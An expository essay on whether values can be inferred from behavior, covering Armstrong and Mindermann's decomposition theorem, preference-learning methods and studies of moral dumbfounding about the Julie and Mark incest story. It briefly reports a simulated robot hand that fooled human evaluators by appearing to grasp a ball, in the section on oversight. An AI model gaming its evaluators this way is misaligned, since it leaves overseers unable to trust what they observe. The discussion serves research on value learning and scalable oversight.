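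On the next account, (p_g, R_π), Iris values each condemnation for its own sake. The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever her policy does and 0 to anything else, and the greedy planner p_g chooses the action with the highest reward. Unlike Ruth, who cares whether siblings become lovers, this Iris would be content in a world full of incest as long as she could keep condemning it.

In the reversed account, (−p_g, −R_π), Iris wants to approve of all three acts but always does the opposite of what she wants. A value learner that adopted this account would try to get her to approve of them.

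All three are among the simplest pairs that fit (Proposition 7). The shortest program for any pair that produces Iris's policy becomes a program for the policy itself with a short added instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these instructions add at most c bits in total, no degenerate pair is more than c bits longer than the simplest pair. If the simplest pair were a million bits long and c were 500, each degenerate pair would be at most 1,000,500 bits long.

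Proposition 8 concerns the reasonable account itself. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. If (p, R) fits Iris, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. In that version she wants families to suffer but does the opposite of what would serve that goal, so she condemns the acts she believes are harmful. The two programs differ in length by at most c bits, and either could be shorter, depending on the programming language. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she hates harm or loves it.

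These propositions do not show that Occam's razor favors the degenerate pairs, because the reasonable pair could still be the simplest, with the others only slightly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that any reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They argue for this but do not prove it, because "reasonable" has no formal definition, and anyone who could supply one would probably have solved the problem already.

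Part of their argument is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation. This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. Conjecture 9 holds only if the pair contains a good deal of information that a short program couldn't extract from the policy.

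Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about disagreement is more relevant. In a 1984 study by Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. If people who see the same behavior disagree about which parts are mistakes, choosing between their views seems to require information that the behavior does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple method for the decomposition. This is weaker evidence, because there may be a short program that nobody has thought of.

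The NIPS reviewer who advised the change of emphasis made the same point, objecting that the draft assumed, without justification, that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even for someone who knows the policy. The reviewer found the authors' later explanation convincing but warned that the constants might be large. If c is large, "among the simplest" could cover an enormous number of pairs. Conjecture 9 seems likely to me on the evidence of disagreement, but it is unproven. If it is false, the reasonable pair might be the simplest by only a few bits, and a value learner would be relying on that margin to conclude that Iris dislikes harm.

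### Corrections and questions are part of the policy

Asking Iris more questions cannot tell an observer more than her full policy does. A policy covers every situation, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's setup the description of a situation can include everything that has happened so far. In one such situation, an interviewer has just convinced Iris that the siblings' act was harmless. If she then withdraws her condemnation, that may seem to show that it rested on a belief about harm, but an observer who knows her policy already knows she would withdraw it. The observer also knows how she would respond to every other correction, and what she would say if asked what she believes or why she objects.

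The degenerate accounts fit all these responses. On the reflex account, Iris's reflex is to say "not OK" before the correction and "OK" after it. On the account where she condemns for its own sake, she values saying "not OK" before the correction and "OK" after it. A more ordinary alternative is that she likes to agree with interviewers. Her beliefs are part of the planner, and the observer sees neither the planner nor the reward function directly, so a change in her answer doesn't by itself show whether the planner or the reward function explains it.

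Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a very simple agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a third button, marked X, and then switches to another. If the outsider presses X again, it switches back. Even though we know the agent's complete algorithm, three descriptions of its values seem natural. It may want to press the first button, with X overriding its wishes; it may want to press the second, with X freeing it from some constraint; or X may change which button it enjoys. In the same way, a correction that flips Iris's verdict might have pressured her, cleared up a misunderstanding or changed her values.

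The theorem is stronger here than results about ordinary records, such as the limit that *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves for what it calls passive history. Suppose Nora and Ruth leave behind identical diaries, but Nora would be better served by lifting the ban and Ruth by keeping it. If a procedure that reads only the diaries recommends lifting the ban with probability q, it is right about Nora with probability q and about Ruth with probability at most 1 − q. It must therefore be wrong about one of them at least half the time, and more diaries of the same kind would not help. The paper notes that interventions or reliable declarations of preference could tell the two apart. This is because Nora and Ruth would respond differently, but inferring different values from their responses requires assuming that the declaration is reliable or that the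 intervention changed only a belief.

That step is a normative assumption, one about what counts as rational or valued, and no observation of behavior can supply it. For example, we might assume that when someone drops a condemnation after learning that an act was harmless, the news changed their beliefs but not their values. Iris's change of mind is then good evidence that she had been worried about harm. Without such an assumption, her change of mind is one more piece of behavior to decompose into beliefs and values. We would need an assumption even if we could look inside her head, because we would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this problem with a game of poker.

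So experiments on condemnation are still worth running. Nora and Ruth have different policies, and a well-designed question can tell them apart under a modest assumption about how people respond to facts. The theorem only rules out doing this without any assumptions.

### Attempts to rescue simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable account of Iris and every other account takes a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their results fail in such a language, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Their propositions require only that a language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner, adding a minus sign or picking the action with the highest reward. In most languages, that last operation takes a simple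 loop. To build a language that favors the reasonable account, a designer would have to put that account into it, and so would already have solved the problem by some other means.

Another proposal is to penalize programs that run slowly. The greedy planner has to check the reward for every action, and under R_π each check means running the whole policy again. With two possible verdicts, Iris would do about twice the necessary work. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so doubling the time adds only one bit. A harsher measure adds the running time itself. Neither measure penalizes the reflex pair, because its planner ignores the rewards and runs the policy once. To avoid the penalty for the other two pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the source code of the reward function. It can then recognize a program that rewards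 whatever the policy does, extract the policy and run it directly. They only sketch this proof, and it changes the definition of a planner, so the reflex pair is the more convincing counterexample.

Some people have suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. This fails because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex is more promising, since it excludes all three pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we can mix the pairs. Iris might condemn by reflex on weekdays and for the sake of condemning on weekends, which puts about half of the complexity in each part. They admit that this mixture may not be the simplest pair that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler. They also observe that most such proposals seem motivated by a wish to get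 around the theorem, without any independent reason to think that planners and values are equally complex.

This argument does not give physicists a reason to abandon simplicity, even though they could "explain" the history of the universe with a law stating that everything happens exactly as it did. Physicists can test rival laws by their predictions about new experiments, but Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts of Iris agree about everything she would do in any situation. No experiment on her could therefore decide between them, although they recommend opposite ways of helping her.

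Readers of Armstrong's essay proposed adding a few common-sense constraints. One suggested requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is effective at achieving it, but then noticed that this tends to pick out simple means instead of ends. When we infer a condemner's values, that is the confusion we want to avoid. Another reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen at breakfast and making a sandwich without stabbing anyone. This seems enough to reject the idea that the reader always does the opposite of what they want.

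Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. A rule that people are neither always rational nor always perverse would eliminate the degenerate pairs. But he worried that many wrong reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Anyone who kept adding examples until only the right one survived would, he thought, in effect be writing it by hand. The reader was not persuaded that so many examples would be needed. Neither showed how much information is needed, and the theorem does not settle that either.

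The most natural objection is that people infer each other's values all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about rationality and values that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. Such assumptions explain the agreement but could still be false, since observers who make the same mistake will also agree. One commenter on Armstrong's essay added that we read each other well mainly within groups of similar people. Even experts disagree about how to interpret condemnations of taboo acts. Haidt and his critics studied the same kind of answers about Julie and Mark, but he saw intuitions that remained after the reasons for them were gone, while his critics saw people who might never have believed that the act was harmless.

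## Choosing the assumptions that make the inference possible

A value learner cannot infer people's values from behavior alone, so it has to assume something about how they think. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. They also warn against assuming too much, since a learner with a wrong model of someone's values can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

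The table lists five candidate assumptions, which concern different parts of the earlier model, C = p·h + r + v. In that model, the strength of a condemnation (C) is the sum of contributions from harm (its probability p times its weight h), a learned rule (r) and a terminal value (v).

| Assumption | Exact statement | What a value learner could then work out |
|---|---|---|
| People are nearly rational | The better an option looks to a person, given her own beliefs and values, the more often she chooses it | How strongly she objects overall (C), but not how p, h, r and v add up to it |
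| Beliefs follow evidence | Her probability of harm is the one Bayes' rule gives for the evidence she has seen | p, if the learner also knows her starting probability and how far she trusts each source |
| Sincere reports track beliefs | When she answers in good faith, she states p, give or take a small random error | p directly |
| People can judge their own errors | A verdict that she calls a mistake on reflection comes from her planner and not from her reward function | Which verdicts to discard |
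| The inner process is open to inspection | One identifiable state in her brain represents p and another represents what she wants | Her beliefs and values separately, even from one verdict |

### How each assumption can fail

Researchers usually express near-rationality as a formula for the probability that a person chooses option a:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·R(a))

R(a) is how good the option seems to her, and β measures how consistently she acts on that. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she almost always picks the option that seems best to her. The formula excludes two of the degenerate accounts of Iris, the judge who condemned three taboo acts. Someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would need a negative β, and someone with no values would condemn only half the time. But the formula allows the account in which Iris values condemning for its own sake, because a perfectly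 rational person with that value would condemn the same acts.

We also need to know β to work out how strong an objection is. If Nora says "not OK" 95% of the time, β times the gap in value between condemning and approving is about 2.9. The gap is then 2.9 if β is 1, and 5.9 if β is 0.5, so the same 95% could come from a mild objection that she states reliably or a strong one that she states erratically.

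Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. In their model, Rawat and Rust explain, a person always picks what she most wants, but her wants include momentary shocks that she feels and the observer cannot see. Computer scientists often treat the same variation as error. Paul condemned Julie and Mark in a moment of disgust. Under the economists' interpretation, he had a brief but real preference, while under the other he made a mistake. Both interpretations fit his verdicts equally well. Both also treat the variation as random, so if incest stories disgust him every time, an observer using either model will infer a stable objection. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of this kind distort the inference.

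The assumption that beliefs follow evidence doesn't settle how much a reader's belief should change when a story stipulates that nobody was harmed. Suppose Nora starts with a 0.6 probability of harm and then reads that nobody got hurt. If she considers that statement 100 times as likely in a harmless case as in a harmful one, her probability falls to about 0.01. If she thinks storytellers gloss over harm and considers the statement only twice as likely, her probability falls to 0.43. She obeys Bayes' rule either way. A value learner given what she read, but not how far she trusted it, could assign her almost any probability below 0.6.

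A weaker version requires only that people's errors shrink with experience, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes of someone learning which films she likes. This is much more plausible for people watching films than for people condemning acts. Nora does not commit incest, and she doesn't learn whether it hurts anyone by condemning it, so she could hold the same false belief for life.

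Asking for p directly avoids these problems, but people may choose an answer that justifies a verdict they have already reached. Ruth thinks the siblings' act is harmless and objects to it anyway. If she feels she has to give the interviewer a reason, she may say that the chance of harm is 0.6. With h = 10, a value learner that treats her report as accurate will attribute all of her condemnation to harm and none of it to a terminal value. Psychologists have evidence that such reports can mislead.

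Letting people identify their own errors seems respectful and would deal with Paul, who withdraws his verdict after ten minutes, but people's judgments about their own errors are unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, and a 2015 study of people's blindness to their own biases. The student who withdrew her condemnation after an interviewer reviewed her answers with her might have reinstated it after talking with her grandmother, and called the withdrawal the mistake. To use her judgment, we have to decide which conversation counts. Philosophers have proposed procedures for this, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann regard all such proposals as underdefined and disputed.

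### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of Texas Hold'em to explore whether inspecting the inner process avoids these problems. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and a pair of tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and then the hand ends.

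Alice calls in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out two procedures that Alice might be following. The money-seeking Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The love-seeking Alice estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half, since she wants to lose. Anyone who could read her procedure would know whether she wanted money or love, although her action alone does not show it.

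This works only if the parts of the procedure represent what their names suggest. A programmer can label any number "chance of winning", and the parts of a brain have no labels. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that we could watch a real Alice play when she knew Bob's cards, but they point out that we would rely on a great many normative assumptions to interpret what we saw.

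The same difficulty would arise with condemnation. Suppose a neuroscientist finds activity in Nora's brain that rises just before she says "not OK". The activity might represent an estimate of harm, disgust, or recognition that the couple are siblings. We would have better reason to call it a belief about harm if it also rose when she considered drunk driving, fell when she read reassuring evidence, and affected whether she phoned a relative to see if they were all right. But we already need a normative assumption to choose those tests.

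### Early attempts to estimate beliefs and values together

Several groups of computer scientists have built such assumptions into programs that infer beliefs or biases along with rewards. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences and particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. The method requires a list of possible biases and a prior probability for each. A psychologist could list the harms people associate with incest, but the choice of priors would largely determine whether a condemner looked more like Nora or Ruth.

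Reddy and colleagues (2018) assumed that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it, and attributed their remaining mistakes to false beliefs about how the world works. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases instead of specifying them. They either started with a model of a noisily rational agent and adjusted it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational one, or trained the model on examples in which the rewards were known. To use the second approach on moral verdicts, we would need examples from condemners whose true values we already knew.

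Gong and Zhang (2020) used ratings of behavior, which are closer to condemnations. They built a model to infer both the rewards and the rater's beliefs about how the world works. According to Marklund and Van Roy, Gong and Zhang assume that a rater scores behavior by how far it departs from what the rater thinks would have been best.

### Choices between unfinished stories

Marklund and Van Roy's own method of learning from choices between short clips does not require the learner to know a person's beliefs in advance. In symbols, it gives each clip this score:

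score = Σ r(s,a) + V(s_end)

The sum covers the rewards r for each situation s and action a in the clip, and V(s_end) is the value she expects to follow from the situation where the clip stops. Her chance of choosing one clip over another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the chosen clip's score minus the other's.

Leaving out V can reverse the inference. In one of their examples, one action is worth 0 and leads to a situation the person values at 1, while another is worth 0.5 and leads to a situation she values at −1. The clips score 1 and −0.5, so she picks the first, which contains the worse action, about 82% of the time. If a learner ignores her expectations and is often given this pair, it will infer that she prefers the worse action.

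The proof that the method recovers her goals uses two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses her preferences among complete futures, including gambles over them. The second is that she has a single set of beliefs, possibly false, about how events unfold, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the futures she associates with the first, given those beliefs, to the futures she associates with the second. If both axioms hold, some pair of r and V fits all her choices, and in any pair that fits, r correctly expresses her preferences among complete futures.

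The theorem also requires that, in the picture, where a clip stops makes no difference to how often each situation occurs in the very long run. Marklund and Van Roy interpret this condition as a belief that the events in a clip have only passing effects. Nora's fears may well violate it. If she thinks that a family broken by incest stays broken, the clip in her picture determines which of two permanent futures follows, and the theorem does not apply to her.

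Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot could not pass through walls. The other thought that it could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one, and so placed a high value on every corner. From about 15,000 choices between short clips, which is a lot of data for a world with 25 squares, the program recovered their shared reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making V two, four or eight times as large slowed the learning considerably, which matters here because someone who condemns incest out of fear for the future has a large V.

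The learning went faster when both clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels out of the comparison. A psychologist could borrow this design by writing two stories about a brother and sister that both end with the family close and the siblings content, but including sex in only one. Nora's fears about what comes next should then cancel, leaving her indifferent, while Ruth would still prefer the story without sex, as would Tomas, who follows a rule. A square on a grid is the same however the robot got there, but Julie and Mark will remember what they did, so the two stories cannot end in exactly the same situation unless the siblings forget.

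A more serious problem is that people may judge each action against the best one available, rather than adding up what is good and bad in a story. Computer scientists call the difference in value between an action and the best available one the action's advantage. Nora expects the siblings' act to turn out at −6 and puts abstaining at 0, so if she judges this way, she gives the act itself a score of −6. A learner that uses Marklund and Van Roy's model can fit her choices perfectly by setting r to −6 for incest and V to 0 everywhere, in which case it will mistake Nora for Ruth.

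Marklund and Van Roy prove that this confusion is harmless if the person's beliefs are correct, since the inferred rewards still rank every course of action in the right order in the real world. If her beliefs are false, none of the three models they compare reliably recovers her goals. Condemnation looks more like a judgment of advantage than a comparison of clips, because someone who calls an act wrong usually means that the actor should have done something else. So to use the method on moral verdicts, we need to know which comparison the condemner is making. Experimenters could influence this by asking which of two stories is better overall instead of whether anyone acted wrongly, but the answer would then no longer be a condemnation.

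### What the evaluator thinks she saw

Marklund and Van Roy also assume that a person's goals depend only on what the clip shows. A reader of the Julie and Mark story may suspect that Julie was secretly distressed that night, which is a belief about events inside the story. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory for beliefs of this kind. It concerns people who supervise AI systems without fully understanding what the systems do. In a well-known case, evaluators watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If we know they believed the hand was grasping the ball, we can attribute their approval to grasping.

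Lang and Forré describe every event by a list of features, each present with some strength. The evaluator gives each feature a positive or negative weight. She rates what she observes by multiplying each weight by the strength she believes the feature has and adding the results. The event's true value, by her own standards, is the same sum calculated with the actual strengths. The learner must know the features, their actual strengths and what the evaluator believes about them, so that only the weights are unknown.

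Nora can illustrate the method. Suppose the features are harm and sex between siblings, and she rates two stories.

| Story | Harm she believes present | Sex between siblings | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julie and Mark | 0.6 | 1 | −6 |
| A driver injures a pedestrian | 1 | 0 | −10 |

From the Julie and Mark rating alone, we know only that 0.6 times her weight on harm plus her weight on sibling sex equals −6. She might give harm −10 and sibling sex 0, or harm 0 and sibling sex −6. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity always consists of the differences in true value that come from changing the weights without changing any rating. In symbols, it is Λ(ker(E) ∩ V), where E turns weights into ratings, ker(E) is the set of weights that E turns into zero ratings, V is the set of weights we consider possible, and Λ turns weights into true values.

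Nora's rating of the driver removes the ambiguity by fixing her weight on harm at −10, so her weight on sibling sex must be 0. More generally, the ambiguity disappears whenever we can write the actual features of every possible event as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed were present in the events she rated. A truly harmless case of incest has features (0, 1), which is the Julie and Mark row minus 0.6 times the driver row. Its value to Nora is therefore −6 − 0.6 × (−10) = 0, so we can infer that she does not object to harmless incest without first convincing her that it exists.

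Lang and Forré give a similar example with a child who rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Knowing how much of each of four features she perceives in each story, they calculate that she likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scariness (1) and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2). In another example, a programmer checks code samples and misses the only security flaw in them. Her ratings contain no information about how much she minds such flaws, and a learner might conclude that she likes them. Adding a sample with a flaw she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misses the original one. Similarly, if a respondent never recognizes coercion in the stories she reads, we cannot learn from her ratings how much she objects to it.

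The method's weakness is that it needs the 0.6. If we assume that Nora accepted the harmlessness stipulation, we enter 0 instead, and her weight on sibling sex becomes −6. Each error of 0.1 in the assumed probability shifts that weight by 1, and if we entered 0.8, we would conclude that she likes sex between siblings. The mathematical condition for the ambiguity to vanish holds in all these cases, so we can't use it to detect a wrong assumption about her beliefs. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximately correct belief models to future work.

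The inference also depends on which features we list. Our calculation treats harm to a family and injury to a pedestrian as one feature. If they are separate, we can't learn anything about incest from the driver story unless we assume that Nora minds both equally. The theory allows such restrictions on the weights, and a restriction that is true can take the place of a missing story. At the other extreme, a list with the single feature "goodness" can represent any evaluator, but we would already have to know her values to say how much goodness each event contains. Lang and Forré therefore want a belief model that is easier to know than the values we hope to infer from it.

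Since nobody can write down a person's features exactly, they prove that a substitute is enough if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in those representations. One version of the AI model would read the whole event, while another would read only what the evaluator saw and should make the same mistakes she does.

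They describe creating that second version as the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest working on tasks where the AI model and the evaluator lack the same information, using an earlier, less capable copy of the model, or instructing the model to think "like a typical human evaluator". They acknowledge that the instruction might change what the model says without changing its internal representations. The word "typical" is also a problem for condemnations. Nora and Ruth read the same story but disagree about how much harm it contains, so a model of the typical reader would misrepresent at least one of them.

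### Beliefs about the one who acts

An evaluator's expectations also depend on whom she is judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's comparisons of their behavior. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car learns from that preference but drives badly, it may go off the cliff.

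This model also assumes that people judge actions by their advantage, but the evaluator works out the advantage for the driver she imagines instead of a perfect one. Her ideal belief about the driver is the one that would lead her to give the most useful training feedback. If her estimate of an action's value differs by δ from the estimate she would make under that belief, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 1 lowers that reward by at most 10. The proof assumes that she states her preferences without error and that the system can learn a separate response for every situation.

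They tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to cross a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs and sometimes moved at random. Simulated evaluators compared its routes under various beliefs about how often it made random moves. The table gives the average reward after training for evaluators who assumed that the agent never moved at random and for those who assumed the correct rate.

| Agent's rate of random moves | Evaluator assumes none | Evaluator is right |
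|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Evaluators with accurate beliefs about the agent's error rate trained the clumsier agents better, though only slightly better when that rate was 0.3. When it was 0.1, evaluators who wrongly assumed the agent was flawless trained it better than those with accurate beliefs.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran an experiment with people. Participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. They then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to leave 46 in each group. They analyzed only the answers that participants gave with extreme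 confidence.

People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we drew one person at random from each group, the chance that the crash viewer was more cautious would exceed the chance of the reverse by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

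The researchers conclude that beliefs about the car's abilities affect preferences. They used GPT-4 to score participants' written comments about the skills the car needed, and found that those who had watched the crash video expressed less confidence in the car's safety. But watching a crash may also make people care more about safety, whatever they think of the car. To attribute the result to a change in belief alone, we must assume that participants' values stayed the same, as we must when Nora drops her condemnation after hearing good news.

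The method does not estimate what an evaluator believes about the agent, so for a moral verdict we would have to find that out separately. For Julie and Mark, that belief is about what people like them will do. A reader who thinks they are impulsive may expect them to break their resolution and tell their parents, while one who thinks they are sensible may expect them to keep the secret. We could ask readers directly what they expect, and that should be easier to answer than a question about harm in general.

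Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct evaluators' beliefs than infer them. They recommend showing people a representative sample of what the system does, and warn that selecting examples to hide its failures would be manipulation. Nobody has a representative sample of incestuous relationships, because courts and clinics see the ones that did damage and couples like Julie and Mark keep theirs secret.

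## Finding out what harm the condemner believes in

To apply Lang and Forré's method to Nora, we need to know how much harm she thinks the story contains. She may think it contains some, even though Julie and Mark come away happy. When Royzman and colleagues asked readers what they believed, most of them expected harm.

### Why a stipulation does not fix belief

Readers who are told that an act in a story is harmless still use what they know about the real world. Royzman and colleagues cite research in which readers had trouble making sense of cats eating carrots, even in a story where cats were vegetarians. In a 1980 experiment, people read cases suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. The experimenters then told them that the evidence was worthless, but this made little difference to their later judgments.

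The story also stops early, so a reader can believe every sentence and still expect one of the siblings to have a breakdown at thirty. An interviewer could address this by insisting that no harm will ever follow, but might then learn less about what the reader believes. Someone who has heard twice that there was no harm may stop mentioning harm to be polite, or because she thinks the exercise requires her to assume there was none. Royzman and colleagues suspected that this had happened in the original interviews, where interviewers told participants who brought up harm that there had been none.

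### What readers of the story expected

In their first study, 24 undergraduates read the story during a class break and rated how believable they found four statements about the siblings' future, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100.

| Statement about Julie and Mark | Mean believability |
|---|---|
| They will keep what happened a secret | 83 |
| They will never have sex with each other again | 37 |
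| The sex will not damage their relationship or their feelings for each other | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

Every student rated at least one of the statements at 40 or lower, and 16 of the 24 rated at least one at 10 or lower. Finally, the students said how the decision would affect the siblings' lives in the real world and how confident they were in that answer. On a scale from −100 (certainly negative) to 100 (certainly positive), the average answer was −68.

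The survey had no question about whether the siblings had done anything wrong, so the students had no stated verdict to defend, though they may have reached one privately.

The second study tested whether people would still have these doubts after an argument. An experimenter interviewed 28 undergraduates one at a time about a version of the story which added that the siblings had no regrets. The 21 students who said the act was not OK then chose their reasons from a printed list, which distinguished harm that will happen from harm that could have happened. They could also add their own reasons. The most common choice, made by 12 of them, was that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally. Eight chose the dangers of inbreeding, although Julie was on the pill and Mark used a condom.

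The experimenter then played devil's advocate, listing the precautions and the privacy and ending with "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody reversed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they listed fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, two of them before hearing the argument. These people showed the usual signs of moral dumbfounding.

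On the last page of the booklet, the experimenter asked the students whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them. All 21 said no, and 19 of them also could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed. The students' beliefs had hardly changed, although the argument had changed what they were willing to say.

The students even dropped most of their "could have harmed" reasons, which the argument did not answer, since a reckless act is still reckless when nobody gets hurt. When the experimenter pointed out the contradiction to 17 of them, all agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Some could not say why they had, but most said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

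A less noticed result of the study is that five of the seven students who did not condemn the act also expected some bad consequence. Since 26 of the 28 participants expected one, the question about consequences barely distinguished those who condemned the act from those who did not. The question about the relationship distinguished them much better, because only one of the seven expected the act to damage it. "No bad consequences" is a very high standard that many acts nobody condemns would fail.

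### One student in fifty-three

The third study was designed to count the people who condemn the siblings with no supporting reason. Its questions were spread over a semester to make students less likely to fit their beliefs to their verdicts. In the first survey, 53 undergraduates said whether the act was OK and why. Four weeks later, they answered the two questions about harm and chose between two principles, one on which breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt and one on which it is wrong regardless. A third survey came two weeks after that.

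About two-thirds of the students condemned the act, and 60% could not believe that the relationship would be unharmed. These tended to be the same people (correlation 0.60). Disgust at the story also went with condemnation, but not significantly after controlling for expected damage to the relationship. The third survey measured how much each person wants to look good and to seem consistent. Neither was related to the answers about the relationship, which makes it less likely that those answers were merely for show.

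Only 14 students believed the act was harmless and also held that a harmless act cannot be wrong. Ten of them had approved of what the siblings did, compared with about seven of the other 39. The researchers interviewed the four of the 14 who had answered "not OK". They included the woman who withdrew her condemnation and the man who had only been describing the prevailing norm. Another woman kept her verdict and gave up the principle that wrongdoing needs a victim. The other man admitted that his answers conflicted but changed none of them. Royzman and colleagues count him as the only case of moral dumbfounding in their sample, a rate of 1.9%.

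They add that this rate is not significantly different from zero, which is an odd test because one genuine case shows that the rate is above zero. The sample is also too small to establish how rare such cases are, since one case in 53 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. All three studies, like the original interviews, used small groups of American students.

In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object to the final interviews. Before the interviews, there were four cases of dumbfounding among 53 students, significantly more than zero. The interviewer then pointed out each student's inconsistency and invited revisions. This is also social pressure, which Royzman and colleagues had blamed for making people look dumbfounded.

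They also object that people can agree with a reason that played no part in their decision. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", even though the crowd was not why he said no. Similarly, a student who ticks a box saying she expects harm may have condemned the siblings for some other reason.

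To test this, they ran three online studies. Participants judged the siblings, explained their judgment in their own words and read a series of counterarguments. They then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong, the act was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Those who chose the last answer were counted as dumbfounded. Participants also answered Royzman and colleagues' questions about harm and norms, so the researchers could apply both a strict filter and a looser one to the same data.

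| Participants | Dumbfounded, with nobody excluded | Excluding everyone who agreed with a harm or norm reason | Excluding only those who had also given that reason in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| 111 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| 502 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Under the strict filter, nine of the 502 people in the largest study (1.8%) were dumbfounded, which is almost exactly what Royzman and colleagues found. But the strict filter removes more than four-fifths of the participants, and about one in ten of those who remain was dumbfounded. Very few people condemn the siblings while rejecting both kinds of reason, largely because few people reject both in the first place.

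Which filter is better depends on what we want to know. If Nora says when asked that she believes there is harm, that is enough to show she believes it, and counting only the beliefs she volunteers would miss many. But neither her agreement nor an explanation in her own words is enough to show that the belief produced her verdict, since people also make up reasons in their own words. Showing that would require changing the belief and seeing whether her verdict changes.

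McHugh and colleagues have good evidence that a yes-or-no question about harm is too crude. In their first study, 12 of the 22 people who said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did had agreed with a harm or norm reason for condemning it. Some people evidently expect harm but do not think it makes the act wrong, perhaps because the siblings chose the risk themselves. In the earlier model, this means p can be high while the weight h is low.

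McHugh and colleagues' other test is less convincing. The second and third studies asked participants whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and how they would rate two people doing something that might hurt either of them. Only one of the 111 people in the second study applied a principle against harm consistently. They conclude that moral judgments probably don't rest on a general harm principle. But a person can accept injuries in boxing and still object to the breakup of a family, and McHugh and colleagues grant that people may hold narrower principles about particular harms.

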